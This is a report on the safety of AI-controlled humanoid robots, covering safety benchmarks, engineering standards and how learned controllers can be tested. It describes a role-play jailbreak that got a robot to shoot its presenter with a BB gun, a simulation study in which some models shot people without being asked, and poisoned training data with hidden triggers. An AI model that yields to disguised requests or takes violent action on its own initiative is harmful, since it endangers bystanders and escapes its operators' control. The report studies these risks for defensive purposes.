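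*ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026) covers a wider range of causes in 66 scenarios and 13 categories. Some scenarios involve physical dangers, such as too much force, nearby heat or steps done in the wrong order. Others use contradictory or ambiguous instructions, or make the scene harder to see by changing the lighting, moving the viewpoint or placing an object in the way. The visual changes matter in the kitchen example, because a model that notices the child in good light may miss her when steam or a cupboard door hides half of her.

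### Google DeepMind's ASIMOV tests

Google DeepMind has published a series of safety tests named after the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) introduced the first, which compares a model's answers about robot behaviour with human judgements.

The second version, released with *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), tests whether a model can judge how severe a risk is and what an action would lead to, using injury scenarios based on real cases. In generated videos, the model has to identify the last moment when someone could have prevented the injury. Another part tests whether the model respects the limits of its own body, such as needing both arms for anything over 10 kg and being unable to lift anything over 20 kg. These skills are useful, but the tests only cover the model's answers, and the LBJ-Bench results show how much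 those can differ from a robot's movements.

In July, Google DeepMind (2026) introduced ASIMOV-Agentic, which comes closer to testing robots' actions. It tests whether the reasoning model refuses unsafe commands in its exchange with the vision-language-action model, can predict that a task is impossible, and asks a person for help when uncertain. The second ability would help when an object is missing, since a robot told to put the pan on a mat should notice that there is no mat.

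The newest test, ASIMOV-Jailbreak, came out with Gemini Robotics 2.5 on 10 November 2026. It measures whether a model resists instructions that disguise an unsafe request as a routine task. EconoTimes reports that Google DeepMind announced a resistance of 99.5% for Gemini 4 Argon, compared with 82% for the earlier Gemini Robotics ER 2. That would reduce successful attacks from 18% to 0.5%, but Google DeepMind did not identify the 99.5% as a score on ASIMOV-Jailbreak. The figure is also for Argon, a general-purpose model, and not for Gemini Robotics 2.5, which moves the robot.

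Even a perfect score would leave most of the danger that Chang and colleagues found. Argon caused harm in 23.8% of their episodes. Across the twelve models, plain instructions led to harm 37.5% of the time and the most heavily disguised ones 36.7%, so disguising a request makes little difference when the danger is in the scene.

### The robot that fired a BB gun

In a video from the YouTube channel InsideAI, a humanoid called Max holds a gun that fires plastic pellets. The presenter, Howell, asks it to shoot him, and it refuses. In the exchange printed in PC Gamer's *YouTube channel discovers a good use case for AI-powered robots*, Max says it "absolutely cannot" harm him. Howell then asks it to play a robot that would like to shoot him. It agrees at once and shoots him in the chest. VnExpress's *AI-powered humanoid robot shoots human after being persuaded* reports that Howell was not injured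 and that the video had over a million views.

The part of the clip about language is believable, because a language model can refuse a direct request and accept the same request as part of a story. But the clip doesn't show whether such a change of wording works on other models, or how often. In LBJ-Bench, a sentence that gave the robot a role and an everyday reason did not increase harm. The harm rate was 34.9% with that sentence and 37.5% with plain instructions.

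The video is much weaker evidence about the movement. Someone had to give the robot a loaded gun and a way to fire it. The language model may have sent the command itself, a simple program may have reacted to its "yes", or a person may have operated the robot by remote control. All three would look the same on film, and viewers can't tell how many attempts the makers cut. Repeated trials, with a log that links each reply to a motor command, would show what caused the movement and how often it happens.

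*We Gave Five AIs a Robot, a Package and a Gun* (Kezin, hronir and Chua, 2026) reports repeated trials, run only in simulation. Five models each controlled an armed robot whose task was to deliver a package. When a protester blocked the entrance to the warehouse, GPT-5.6 shot the protester in 21 of 30 runs and then continued the delivery. In 20 of 30 runs, Gemini 4 Neon shot a man who was beating a worker. Nobody had asked either model to shoot.

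The other three models, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, never shot anyone. That is encouraging, but with no shots in 30 runs of a scene, the true rate could still be almost 10%.

### Tampering with models and robots

People can also make a robot dangerous on purpose. MuTRAP, a paper from the 2026 robotics conference IROS, shows that poisoned training data can give an attacker control over a robot's movements. An insecure wireless link can do the same without any change to the model. Most of the tests described here can't reveal either problem, because they assume that the training data are sound and that commands come from the rightful user. Developers therefore need to control where their training data come from and secure the robot's connections.

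### Defences and what each one misses

Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares the company's safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese. Each has holes, but together they should stop most accidents. This works only if the safeguards have different weaknesses.

Written rules are the easiest defence to add. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* describes methods for generating and automatically amending a "constitution", a list of principles that the model receives with its instruction. With the best generated constitution, a model's answers agreed with human judgement in 84.3% of cases on the first ASIMOV test, more often than without rules. The model still disagreed with people in about one case in six.

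A rule also helps only if the model recognises that it applies. "Never put anything hot within a child's reach" does not help if the model mistakes the pan for an empty one or overlooks the child. The living-beings reminder in LBJ-Bench probably helped because it drew attention to the victims, but harm still occurred in 30.4% of episodes.

A second model can check the plan before the robot moves. The figures from LBJ-Bench make this look promising, since most models judge risks far better than they act on them. Claude Fable 5.2 caused harm in 26.0% of episodes and failed to recognise 6.6% of the instructions as risky. If those errors were independent, a separate check by the same model would leave harm in

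$$0.26 \times 0.066 \approx 1.7\%$$

of the episodes. They are probably not, any more than those of two person detectors trained on the same images. The figures for risk judgement also come only from hazardous scenes, where a model that called everything risky would score 100%. A checker like that would soon annoy its owner, who might switch it off.

A checker that approves the plan only once also can't react to a child who arrives later. To react, it would have to process new images throughout the task, quickly enough to stop the arm.

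The third defence is a set of conventional limits beneath the models, such as caps on force and speed, a minimum distance from people, and the filters on movement described earlier. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device Model Card* recommends combining a vision-language-action model with a reasoning model above it and safety-critical controllers below it, which the robot's developer has to supply. Google's models can also detect people and stop work when someone comes near, but Google DeepMind says this is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

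Conventional limits have a great advantage: they work no matter what the model has misunderstood. Popular AI draws the same conclusion from RoboHarm and treats a model's refusals as a weak physical barrier. But limits on force and speed mainly address collisions, which are only one of the six kinds of hazard in LBJ-Bench. They don't prevent a robot from slowly and gently putting medicine next to a baby or a tissue box on a lit burner.

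A conventional stop can even make things worse. When a pan slows down at a rate $a$, the surface of the oil tilts, and at the rim of a pan with radius $R$ it rises by about

$$\Delta h = R\,\frac{a}{g}$$

Oil that sits 1 cm below the rim of a 24 cm pan reaches the rim when the pan decelerates at about 0.8 m/s². A robot that walks at 0.5 m/s and stops in 0.3 seconds decelerates at 1.7 m/s², so it would spill hot oil towards the person it stopped for. If it took a full second to stop, the oil would rise only 0.6 cm without sloshing, but sloshing can nearly double that, which could still spill the oil.

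The robot would therefore need a gentler stop when it carries hot oil, and its safety controller would have to detect the oil without relying on the model it is meant to guard against. An infrared thermometer in the wrist could detect a hot pan without having to recognise it, and a simple program could then prevent the robot from carrying the pan near people. However, no comparably simple sensor can tell a bottle of medicine from a bottle of water.

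## Which safety standards cover humanoid robots

Technical standards set many of the conventional limits on a robot's force, speed and distance, and most robot standards cover one kind of machine in one kind of place. A general-purpose humanoid is hard to fit into this system because its owner can use it in a warehouse one day and at a public show the next.

*A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025) presents the findings of a study group set up by the engineering association IEEE. It reports that the specialised robot standards rest on an unwritten assumption that the robot has a fixed base or stays upright by itself. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025), a review of 121 studies, found that work on adapting the key standards lags behind the technology.

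### How the standards build on each other

Machine-safety standards come in three layers. ISO 12100, the only "type A" standard, sets out how to find hazards and reduce risks on any machine. "Type B" standards each deal with one aspect of safety across many machines. For example, ISO 13849-1 uses performance levels to show that a safety function is reliable enough, while IEC 62061 uses safety integrity levels (SIL). ISO 13850 covers emergency stops, and ISO 13855 covers safe distances.

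A "type C" standard turns general duties into specific requirements for one kind of machine. ISO 12100 requires a manufacturer to assess the risk that a robot arm hits someone. ISO 10218, the type C standard for industrial robots, settles part of that assessment in advance. According to Prather and Keller, it requires performance level d or SIL 2 for the typical safety functions that guard against the highest risks.

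The type A and type B standards apply to humanoid robots as they do to any other machine, but no published type C standard for humanoids deals with active balance. Each manufacturer therefore has to decide how much stability is enough and prove, without an agreed test, that its robot meets that level.

### Where a walking robot drops out

Part 1 of ISO 10218 treats the robot as "partly completed machinery", and Part 2 covers the finished application, from integration to decommissioning (ISO, 2025). The US has adopted both as R15.06-2025 and added a third part for users. But ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of a robot that moves around, according to a 2025 proposal for a new standard that MTA, a British manufacturing trade association, put out for comment.

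An engineer can still apply parts of ISO 10218 to a humanoid's arms, such as the contact limits, but other parts cause problems. One example is "monitored standstill", a term that Robotics and Automation News (2025) lists among the changes in the US edition. It means that an arm stays under power while a safety function checks that it doesn't move. A biped constantly moves slightly to keep its balance. If someone bumps it and it takes a step, the check fails, and cutting the power in response would make the robot fall.

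ISO 3691-4, the standard for driverless industrial trucks, excludes robots that need active control to stay balanced. ISO's planned standard for industrial mobile robots also excludes them.

The US standard R15.08 comes closest to covering humanoid robots. Prather and Keller call its first part the only safety standard that doesn't exclude legged robots. It covers industrial mobile robots, and a humanoid with working arms could count as "Type C", its category for a mobile base with a manipulator (unrelated to type C standards). The standard requires the robot to stay stable while it travels, but addresses only one cause of instability, a load that is too heavy or too far from the base.

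A calculation shows how little that proves about a biped. If a robot of mass $M$ holds a load $m$ at a distance $d$ in front of its centre of mass, the combined centre of mass moves forward by

$$x = \frac{m\,d}{M + m}$$

If a 70 kg humanoid holds a 10 kg load 40 cm in front of its centre of mass, the combined centre of mass is 5 cm further forward. If the robot's toes reach 10 cm ahead of the original centre of mass, it passes the static stability test, and it would pass with a load of up to 23 kg. With or without the load, it would still fall over as soon as its power failed.

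In September 2026 the US trade association A3 completed the R15.08 series with a part on users' responsibilities in daily operation, according to Automation World's *New ANSI Standard Completes Industrial Mobile Robot Safety Series* (2026). The new part gives US warehouses some guidance on running such a robot, but it doesn't supply the missing balance test.

Outside industry, the main standard is ISO 13482. It covers personal care robots, in particular mobile servants, physical assistants and person carriers (ISO, 2014). A humanoid that fetches cups is plausibly a mobile servant. The standard calls for robots designed "to minimize mechanical instability", including falls, and refers to two wheelchair standards for stability. Prather and Keller point out that the wheelchair standards don't cover machines that balance themselves or change their base of support with every step.

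The revised ISO 13482 will extend to service robots in personal and commercial use. The final draft was registered on 24 July 2025, according to *ISO/FDIS 13482*, an entry in the catalogue of Serbia's standards institute (ISS). ISO still listed it at that stage in June 2026, and there is no sign of a published edition since, so the 2014 version remains in force.

The US standard UL 3300 covers service, communication, information, education and entertainment robots. A dancing humanoid fits that description better than it fits the three types in ISO 13482. Prather and Keller still want UL to develop a safety certification for home humanoids.

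| Robot and place of use | Closest standard | Position of a two-legged humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed arm in a factory | ISO 10218:2025 (US: R15.06-2025) | Useful for its arms; walking not covered |
| Driverless truck in a warehouse | ISO 3691-4 | Excluded |
| Mobile robot with an arm, US industry | R15.08 | Not excluded, but no test of active balance |
| Servant robot in a home | ISO 13482:2014 | Covered; no test of active balance |
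| Service robot in a shop or hotel | Revised ISO 13482 | Probably covered; not yet published |
| Entertainment robot, US | UL 3300 | Probably covered |
| Self-balancing robot in a workplace closed to the public | ISO 25785-1 | Covered; still a draft |

### ISO 25785-1, the planned standard for robots that balance

The 2025 proposal led to ISO 25785-1. According to MTA's notice, which doesn't name the proposer, the standard was proposed because self-balancing robots were already in use in industrial facilities, their number was likely to grow, and no ISO standard for them existed or was in development.

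The new standard applies to robots with "actively controlled stability". ISO defines these as robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. The definition includes four-legged robots and machines that balance on two wheels, but not a humanoid torso on a stable wheeled base.

To be covered, the robot must also work in an "industrial environment", meaning a workplace where the public is excluded or has restricted access. A supermarket's locked stockroom would probably qualify, but its sales floor would not. The standard would therefore stop covering a humanoid when it carried goods from the stockroom onto the sales floor, even though the people there are untrained and include children.

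The standard also excludes robots whose speed and direction of travel are solely under an operator's control. The committee may have reasoned that the operator can steer clear of people, as a forklift driver can. But a humanoid's operator only chooses where it goes. The balance controller still places the feet, and if it fails, the robot falls as hard as one that navigates on its own.

This could exclude many robots, because developers often steer humanoids by remote control to collect training data, including in factories. But if a robot can override the operator by stopping in front of an obstacle, a manufacturer could argue that its travel is not "solely" under the operator's control. The final text should make clear whether remote-controlled robots are covered, and preferably include them, since the main hazard is the same.

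The draft also leaves out hazards from loads that are dangerous in themselves, such as acids or molten metal. It could cover the risk of a humanoid falling while carrying acid, but not the hazard of the acid itself.

Part 1 covers the robot. ISO plans to develop a separate Part 2 later, covering how the robot is integrated into a particular application. In the Siemens work cell, for example, much of the safety depended on where the light curtain and stop button were placed and how large the walking area was. A manufacturer can't settle these details in advance for every customer, so Part 1 alone will not cover site decisions such as the layout of warehouse aisles.

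The latest known status of Part 1 is from June 2026, when ISO listed it as a committee draft under consultation. The committee still has to agree on the draft, and ISO's wider membership then comments and votes before final approval. Novanta, a component maker that takes part in the working group, reports in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* that work began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable, which would mean publication around mid-2028. Even if half-yearly shipments stayed at the 19,000 to 25,000 humanoids that research firms counted for the first half of 2026, manufacturers would ship another 76,000 to 100,000 by then.

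A parallel European version is under way. DIN's *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability* gives 9 January 2026 as the project's start date.

Novanta says the group wants to define safety outcomes and let manufacturers choose how to achieve them. This makes sense because a rule written around today's controllers could be obsolete by 2028. But an outcome such as "the robot reaches a stable stance after a stop command" is only useful if a laboratory can check it. The standard would need to specify the walking speeds, floors, loads and pushes to test, the number of trials and the acceptable number of falls. Otherwise, two manufacturers could both claim to comply after very different tests.

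### What the IEEE study group found

IEEE formed its humanoid study group in June 2024 to do preparatory work for new standards, not to write them, according to The Robot Report. More than 60 people took part (Hernández Dalas, 2025, *IEEE study group publishes framework for humanoid standards*). The group's findings cover classification, stability and interaction with people.

The group recommends classifying every robot by its physical capabilities, behaviour and use, with a separate scale for each feature, rather than defining "humanoid robot". A definition that required two legs or a head would miss robots that pose the same dangers, while one based on any human-like feature would include too many machines.

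On the example locomotion scale, a robot with a fixed base is at level 0 and one that is stable without power is at level 1. A balancing robot is at level 2, one that can also take steps is at level 3, and one that can hold on to a handrail is at level 4. The interaction scale runs from robots kept apart from everyone, through those that work with trained people, to those that meet children, patients and other vulnerable people. Rating locomotion and interaction separately is more useful than a label such as "industrial humanoid", because moving a robot from a warehouse to a school changes its interaction level but not its locomotion level.

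The group also proposes a scale for what a robot does after an emergency stop, a fault or a loss of power:

| Level | Response |
|---|---|
| 0 | Power to all components goes off at once |
| 1 | Brakes absorb the robot's energy |
| 2 | The robot curls up to endanger a smaller area |
| 3 | It checks its surroundings and moves to a safe state as safely as it can |
| 4 | It always moves in such a way that a failure would not endanger anyone nearby |

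Digit 5 would probably count as level 3, because Agility says its reaction depends on the person it detects. But the scale rates a robot by the highest level it can reach, so a robot that usually kneels safely but collapses when its computer crashes would still get a 3. A safety rating should also show how often the robot responds at its highest level, and what it does when it can't. Level 4 may be impossible in a crowd, because a robot with people on every side has no safe direction to fall.

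Prather and Keller see stability as the main technical barrier. They argue that a standard can't require manufacturers to eliminate the hazard of falling, because a robot that balances actively can always lose its balance. A standard can only require them to reduce the risk and assess what remains. The usual rule that a stop must create no new hazards is also hard to apply, because a robot may have to swing an arm or step sideways to stop without falling, and either movement could hit someone.

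The group proposes a set of standard tests. In one, testers push and pull the robot while it stands on flat, sloping and uneven surfaces, and record the largest disturbance it withstands and how long it takes to recover. Others cover walking over obstacles, carrying loads of different sizes, handling objects, recovering from a fall, and passing an object to a person. The next step would be to decide which results are good enough for a given workplace.

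When the group reported in September 2025, no published standard test had been designed specifically for humanoids. The standards organisation ASTM International was working on tests for legged robots and already had more than 20 for emergency-response robots, some of which could be adapted. According to The Robot Report, the US standards institute NIST has since proposed a common test apparatus and plans to give a limited number to US humanoid makers for free. NIST's benchmark is for performance, however, and a robot that handles objects well can still fall dangerously when someone presses the stop button.

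The group warns that a human-like body leads people to expect more understanding than the robot has. Someone who sees a face turn towards them may assume that the robot has noticed them and will wait. The group therefore recommends guidelines on user training, the safety of shared tasks and robot behaviour that people can interpret. HRI4Humanoids' *Towards Standards for Human-Robot Interaction for Humanoid Robots* describes a separate, ongoing effort to collect expert advice on technical specifications for distance, touch, gaze and gestures.

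The report's review of particular uses is less convincing. It describes most warehouse risks as manageable if manufacturers apply existing standards, but its chapter on stability concludes that those standards can't be applied directly to humanoids. It also describes the physical risks as modest for robots that receive customers. That may be true of a robot standing behind a desk, but its list of nine uses omits stage shows, which account for most of the known injuries.

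### Can a standard test how people behave?

Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher at South Korea's Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, has a different objection to the revised ISO 13482. In an interview with IEEE Spectrum, *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026), Lee argues that safety at home depends on how the person and the robot affect each other. The robot's movement changes what the person does, which changes what the robot detects and does next. Lee thinks the revision recognises some of the resulting hazards but sets no binding criteria or tests for them.

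Suppose an older man leans on a humanoid's arm to get out of a chair. The balance controller treats his weight as a push, and the robot takes a step to recover. The arm moves away, and the man falls. The robot hasn't hit him, exceeded a force limit or lost its balance, so a test of the robot alone could miss the danger.

Safety tests for personal care robots already exist in a companion document described by iTeh Standards' *Robotics — Application of ISO 13482*, but manufacturers choose which tests to carry out based on their own risk assessment. A manufacturer that doesn't foresee people leaning on the robot may never test for it. The revised standard accounts for physical contact between people and robots, so Lee's criticism applies mainly to behaviour, not to the force of a blow.

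Repeatable tests for human behaviour are hard to write because people react differently, but a laboratory could still test common situations. A weighted dummy could lean on the robot's arm, a child-sized dummy could pull its hand from below, and volunteers in harnesses could walk towards it with a walking frame. These tests wouldn't cover "the full range" of human conditions that Lee wants, but they would be much better than leaving the matter to advisory text.

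Lee also asks whose way of walking should count as normal. The working groups don't systematically include older adults, although makers of care robots often have them in mind as users. A detector tested only with people who walk briskly may misjudge someone who shuffles and stops. A manufacturer could exclude such users in the manual, but Lee argues that a robot safe only with healthy adults in standardised rooms isn't really a home robot.

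### The same robot in a warehouse and at a show

The specialised standards that apply to a humanoid robot largely depend on how and where it is used. Suppose a company owns a 70 kg humanoid that navigates a closed warehouse by itself and carries boxes. If the company lends it to a shopping mall, where an operator steers it onto a stage and starts a martial-arts routine, most of those standards change, even though the hardware and balance controller stay the same.

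| Document | Closed warehouse | Show in a mall |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 12100 | Applies | Applies |
| ISO 13849-1 or IEC 62061, ISO 13850, ISO 13855 | Apply to the stop function and distances | Apply in the same way |
| ISO 10218-2 | Guide for the arms and the work area | Outside its scope |
| R15.08, if in the US | Applies to a mobile robot with arms | Outside its scope |
| ISO 13482:2014 | Outside its scope | Doubtful, as a stage performer is none of the three main types |
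| Revised ISO 13482, once published | Outside its scope | Probably applies |
| UL 3300, if in the US | Outside its scope | Probably applies |
| ISO 25785-1, once published | Applies | Excluded because the public is present and an operator steers the robot |

In the warehouse, the company can build a reasonable safety case from several documents. It can assess the risks under ISO 12100, keep people out with a barrier and use certified devices to detect anyone who enters. The main gap is the robot's ability to stop without falling, but a fall is less dangerous when the barrier keeps people away.

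Standards cover the show less well, and it puts more people at risk, but the general standards are still relevant. A child climbing over a rope is foreseeable misuse, so anyone properly assessing the risk under ISO 12100 should have concluded that the cordon and spoken warnings in Linyi were not enough, and should have considered how to interrupt a kick once the routine had begun. The danger was even easier to foresee in Xiangyang, where there was no barrier.

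A type C standard for shows could turn those conclusions into requirements that an inspector can check in a few minutes, such as a minimum distance, a solid barrier and a working way to stop a routine. ISO 4448-1, a technical report on robots in public areas such as pavements, explicitly includes legged robots and similarly introduces a "shy distance", the least distance a robot should try to keep from untrained bystanders. Prather and Keller note that the standards for mobile robots instead base the distance on how the robot stops. A calculated distance suits each robot better, but a fixed one is easier for a mall manager to check because it only takes a tape measure.

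Future standards may make the requirements for industrial and public use more similar. ISO 25874, still a working draft, would set safety requirements common to industrial and service robots. It could give the robot in this example at least some of the same requirements on both days, but it excludes the industrial robots that ISO 10218 already covers. In August 2026, China's industry ministry published a draft plan for at least 100 humanoid standards by 2028. The plan includes testing, safety governance and particular uses, but of those uses, Xinhua describes specific requirements only for the industrial ones.

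## Why standard safety ratings do not fit learned controllers

Any future standard for balancing robots will need a way to grade the balancing software. Under ISO 13849-1, performance level d requires fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours (a PFHD below 10⁻⁶), and level e requires fewer than one per 10 million hours (below 10⁻⁷). Ding and colleagues had no such figure for the balancing policy in their Siemens work cell.

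More data alone wouldn't solve this. A performance level assumes that engineers specified the function in advance, know how often its parts fail, built its software by a checked process, and can list and detect its faults. A trained policy fits none of these assumptions well.

### What a performance level assumes

A light curtain must stop the arm when anything at least 30 mm thick interrupts a beam, and an inspector can check the device against that requirement. A trained policy has no equivalent requirement to check against. *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (Bureau of Indian Standards, 2024), India's word-for-word adoption of the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, explains that the choice of training data and training objective takes the place of a written specification. This makes even simple goals hard to check. Before anyone can test whether a network detects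 every pedestrian, someone has to define who counts as one, including cases such as a person in a wheelchair.

An engineer could still write a specification for balance, such as staying upright after a push of 23 N·s on a dry floor, and test the robot against it. But training doesn't guarantee that the network will meet the specification, and the specification doesn't limit what the robot may do after a harder push.

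Engineers calculate a contactor's failure rate from the number of switching cycles it survives, the share of its failures that are dangerous, and its planned service life. A network doesn't wear out, and every robot in a fleet may run an identical copy. How often it does something dangerous depends on the situations it meets:

$$\lambda = \sum_s r_s\,p_s$$

Here $r_s$ is how many times an hour situation $s$ occurs, and $p_s$ is the probability that the policy does something dangerous in it. Suppose a robot falls 1% of the times people jostle it. In a closed warehouse, people might jostle it once in 10,000 hours, which gives a rate of 10⁻⁶ falls per hour. At shows, they might jostle it once in ten hours, which gives 10⁻³. The rate is a thousand times higher at shows, although the hardware and software are the same. A contactor's failure rate also depends on use, but mainly on how often it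 switches, which a designer can count.

Conventional software has no failure rate either, so the standards regulate how engineers develop it. According to TR 5469, engineers usually match each risk with one or more countermeasures, keep these from interfering with each other, and test each one separately. In a network, the countermeasures may be training examples, and adding examples to deal with one risk can change how the network responds to another.

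Code coverage, a common measure of how much of a program the tests have run, is also nearly useless for neural networks. A network performs almost the same arithmetic for every input, so a single test can run nearly all the code and reveal very little.

Safety engineers also list the ways a part can fail and estimate the diagnostic coverage, which is the share of dangerous failures that automatic checks would catch. In the Siemens reference design, two channels check each other and coverage is at least 99%. But two computers running the same policy on the same readings would choose the same bad step, so comparing them would not catch it. Munn and colleagues' monitor for the G1 caught 56 of 63 abnormal runs, or 89%. That would be low coverage under ISO 13849-1, and even 89% overstates it, because the researchers chose which faults to test.

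A robot can also cause harm without having a fault. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022) defines a fault as an abnormal condition that may reduce a unit's ability to perform a required function. A robot replaying a recorded movement can kick a child who walks into its path even when every chip, sensor and motor is working properly. The kick counts as a failure only if someone has specified that the robot must not kick people.

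### How much testing would be enough

Testers can avoid most of these problems by treating the policy as a sealed box and counting its dangerous failures. If these occur at a constant average rate $\lambda$, the probability of seeing none in $T$ hours is $e^{-\lambda T}$. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below $\lambda$, testers need enough hours to bring this probability down to 5%:

$$e^{-\lambda T} \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad T \ge \frac{\ln 20}{\lambda} \approx \frac{3}{\lambda}$$

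| Rate to rule out | Hours needed with no dangerous failure | Time for 1,000 robots working 16 hours a day | Hours needed if one failure occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ per hour (limit for level d) | 3 million | about 190 days | 4.7 million |
| 10⁻⁷ per hour (limit for level e) | 30 million | about 5 years | 47 million |

Agility Robotics reports more than 65,000 hours of operation. Even if its robots had no dangerous failures in that time, this would only show a dangerous failure rate below about 5 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, which corresponds to level a, the lowest.

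The test hours also have to resemble real use, which TR 5469 treats as a key assumption behind any statistical evidence about an AI system. A million hours in a closed warehouse would show little about a robot's safety in a shopping mall. TR 5469 suggests including rare but serious events more often than they occur in real use. This makes a test more informative, but testers have to know how rare the events are to convert the result back into an hourly failure rate.

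Some tests can go much faster. If a robot in normal use has to stop once an hour, a failure rate below 10⁻⁶ per hour means fewer than one failed stop in a million. A test that triggers a stop every minute would reach the 3 million stops needed in 50,000 hours, or about two days with a thousand robots. But the test would need a realistic mix of loads, floors, pushes and points in the robot's stride. It would also miss falls that happen between stops, and a robot that stands among people has to keep its balance all the time.

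Simulation is faster still. Figure trained its balance controller in more than 200,000 parallel simulations. Even at normal speed, that many simulated robots would complete 3 million hours in 15 hours. The result would apply to real robots only if the simulator were accurate enough, and according to Egawa and Mariani, the effect of hardware delays on feedback loops is hard to simulate. TR 5469 recommends physical tests to check the simulator and to find problems that nobody thought to simulate.

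### What a model update does to the count

Strictly speaking, test hours apply only to the version of the policy that ran during them. A developer with a thousand robots who retrains the policy every month collects 480,000 hours per version. That is enough to show a rate below about 6 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, but level d requires 3 million hours. To collect that many in a month, the developer would need about 6,200 robots. Level e would take about 62,000, more than twice as many as all makers shipped in the first half of 2026, according to the research firms' counts.

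A new version will often behave much like the old one, so discarding all earlier evidence seems too strict. The developer could run both versions on recorded situations and compare their outputs. But a change that hardly affects average behaviour can still greatly change behaviour in a rare state, and rare states largely determine whether a robot fails once or ten times in a million hours.

Evidence about one part of a robot's control system is more likely to stay valid when an update changes a different part. If a developer replaces the language model that interprets instructions and leaves the balance controller alone, the hours the robot has already run still count as evidence about its balance, as long as the new model doesn't command movements that the old one never did.

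TR 5469 warns that continuous improvement gradually moves a function away from the behaviour engineers tested. In its example classification, AI may keep learning during operation only if it can't affect a safety function. A fixed policy is easier to assess, but a known weakness stays in the robot until the developer has tested a replacement.

### Which failures the rules cover

ISO 12100 requires manufacturers to assess every foreseeable hazard, so in a general sense it covers all the failures in the table. The last column shows whether a published standard that applies to robots also gives an agreed way to demonstrate that the risk is low enough.

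| Failure | Example | Rules that touch it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-distribution state | A suspended robot thrashes | TR 5469 describes monitors but sets no requirements; ISO 21448 is for road vehicles | Uncovered |
| Missed person | A network overlooks a kneeling worker | IEC 61496 and ISO 13849-1 for certified sensors; ISO 13855 for distances | Partly covered: light curtains, but not a network's recognition errors |
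| Misread instruction | A robot puts hot oil within a child's reach | Limits on force, speed and distance | Partly covered: collisions only |
| Poisoned data | A hidden trigger changes the robot's movement | IT security standards such as ISO/IEC 27001 | Partly covered: access to data, but not harmful examples already in them |
| Changed model | A retrained policy falls in a state that the old one handled | ISO 13849-1, for changes to safety-related software | Uncovered for a policy without a rating |
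| For comparison: a failed chip in a safety controller | A stop signal gets lost | ISO 13849-1 and IEC 62061 | Covered |

Long tests may not reveal that an attacker has poisoned a network's training data. According to TR 5469, the attacker can design the data so that the network behaves correctly on normal test inputs. Three million hours without a failure might then mean only that nobody had used the input that triggers the bad behavior. Sárosi found fewer studies of humanoid cybersecurity than of physical safety.

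### Standards written for AI

ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (January 2024), notes that mature functional safety standards don't deal with AI and that some forbid it. The report offers a way to classify AI by its role and by how well engineers can verify it, but sets no requirements.

A balance policy that carries out a protective stop has the most demanding role in this scheme, because it makes automatic decisions inside a safety function. If engineers can make up for the gaps in existing standards with additional tests and design measures, the policy belongs in Class II, and they can write suitable requirements for it. Otherwise it belongs in Class III, for which, according to the report, no adequate methods are known. A policy that only has to stop and sit down on a flat floor is more likely to qualify for Class II than one that has to recover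 from any push on any surface.

The ISO/IEC TS 22440 series will build on the report. BSI, the British standards body, says that experts in AI and in functional safety are writing the series together. Part 1 will set requirements to be used alongside existing functional safety standards, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* describes Part 2 as guidance, and Part 3 will give examples.

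*AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (2025) listed all three parts as newly approved projects. Part 3 has since become a committee draft, and its comment period closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. DIN also lists Part 1 as a project. The series is for all industries, so it will probably leave balance tests to a robot standard such as ISO 25785-1.

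Car makers already have a standard, ISO 21448, for the "safety of the intended functionality". It covers hazards that arise when a function works as designed but isn't good enough for the situation. Developers look for conditions that trigger dangerous behaviour, such as low sun that blinds a camera. They improve the function or restrict its use, and test for dangerous situations they haven't yet identified. A robot maker could use the same method to look for postures in which a detector misses a person, or floors on which a stop fails.

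*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) describes a companion document, ISO/PAS 8800, which adds a safety process for AI in road vehicles. Developers base the AI's requirements partly on a definition of the inputs it must handle and on weaknesses they discover during use. *ISO IEC ITU coordination* (2026) lists February 2026 proposals for a Part 1 on definitions and a Part 2 on general requirements.

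The method transfers to humanoids better than the usual fallback. Sun and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that pulls over when something goes wrong, but a stopped car, unlike a standing humanoid, stays upright without any software.

UL 4600, a US standard written mainly for driverless vehicles, relies on a safety case, which is a structured argument that a product is safe enough for a stated use, with evidence for every claim. The standard doesn't set a maximum failure rate. For a humanoid behind a barrier, the developer could argue that a fall can't reach anyone and support this with the robot's height and its distance from the barrier, without knowing how often the policy fails. If the developer instead claims that the robot rarely falls, supporting that claim still takes millions of hours of testing.

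ISO is also preparing a standard for training data, *Humanoid robot datasets*, for humanoids on legs or wheels. It covers the data from planning to disposal, including quality, security and privacy. The ballot on its committee draft, ISO/CD 26264-1, opened on 30 June 2026. The standard could make poisoned or one-sided data less likely, but good data don't guarantee safe behaviour. It may have less effect on balance controllers, which learn largely in simulation.

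### Containing an unrated policy

A common reply to these difficulties is that the policy doesn't need a rating if a certified conventional layer can contain it. This is convincing for a fixed arm. If the arm exceeds a speed or position limit, a safety controller cuts the power, whatever the policy commands. The safety chain's rating doesn't depend on the policy, so the developer can retrain the policy without invalidating the rating.

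TR 5469 describes three forms of containment, all harder to apply to a robot on two legs. In one, a conventional back-up takes over when the AI does something unsafe. The example in TR 5469 is switching off the power, which would make a two-legged robot fall.

Another form restricts the AI's commands to a safe range. That range can be narrow for an arm, but leg limits strict enough to prevent a hard kick might also prevent the quick step that keeps the robot from falling. According to the report, simple limits can leave an AI component doing little more than imitating the limiter.

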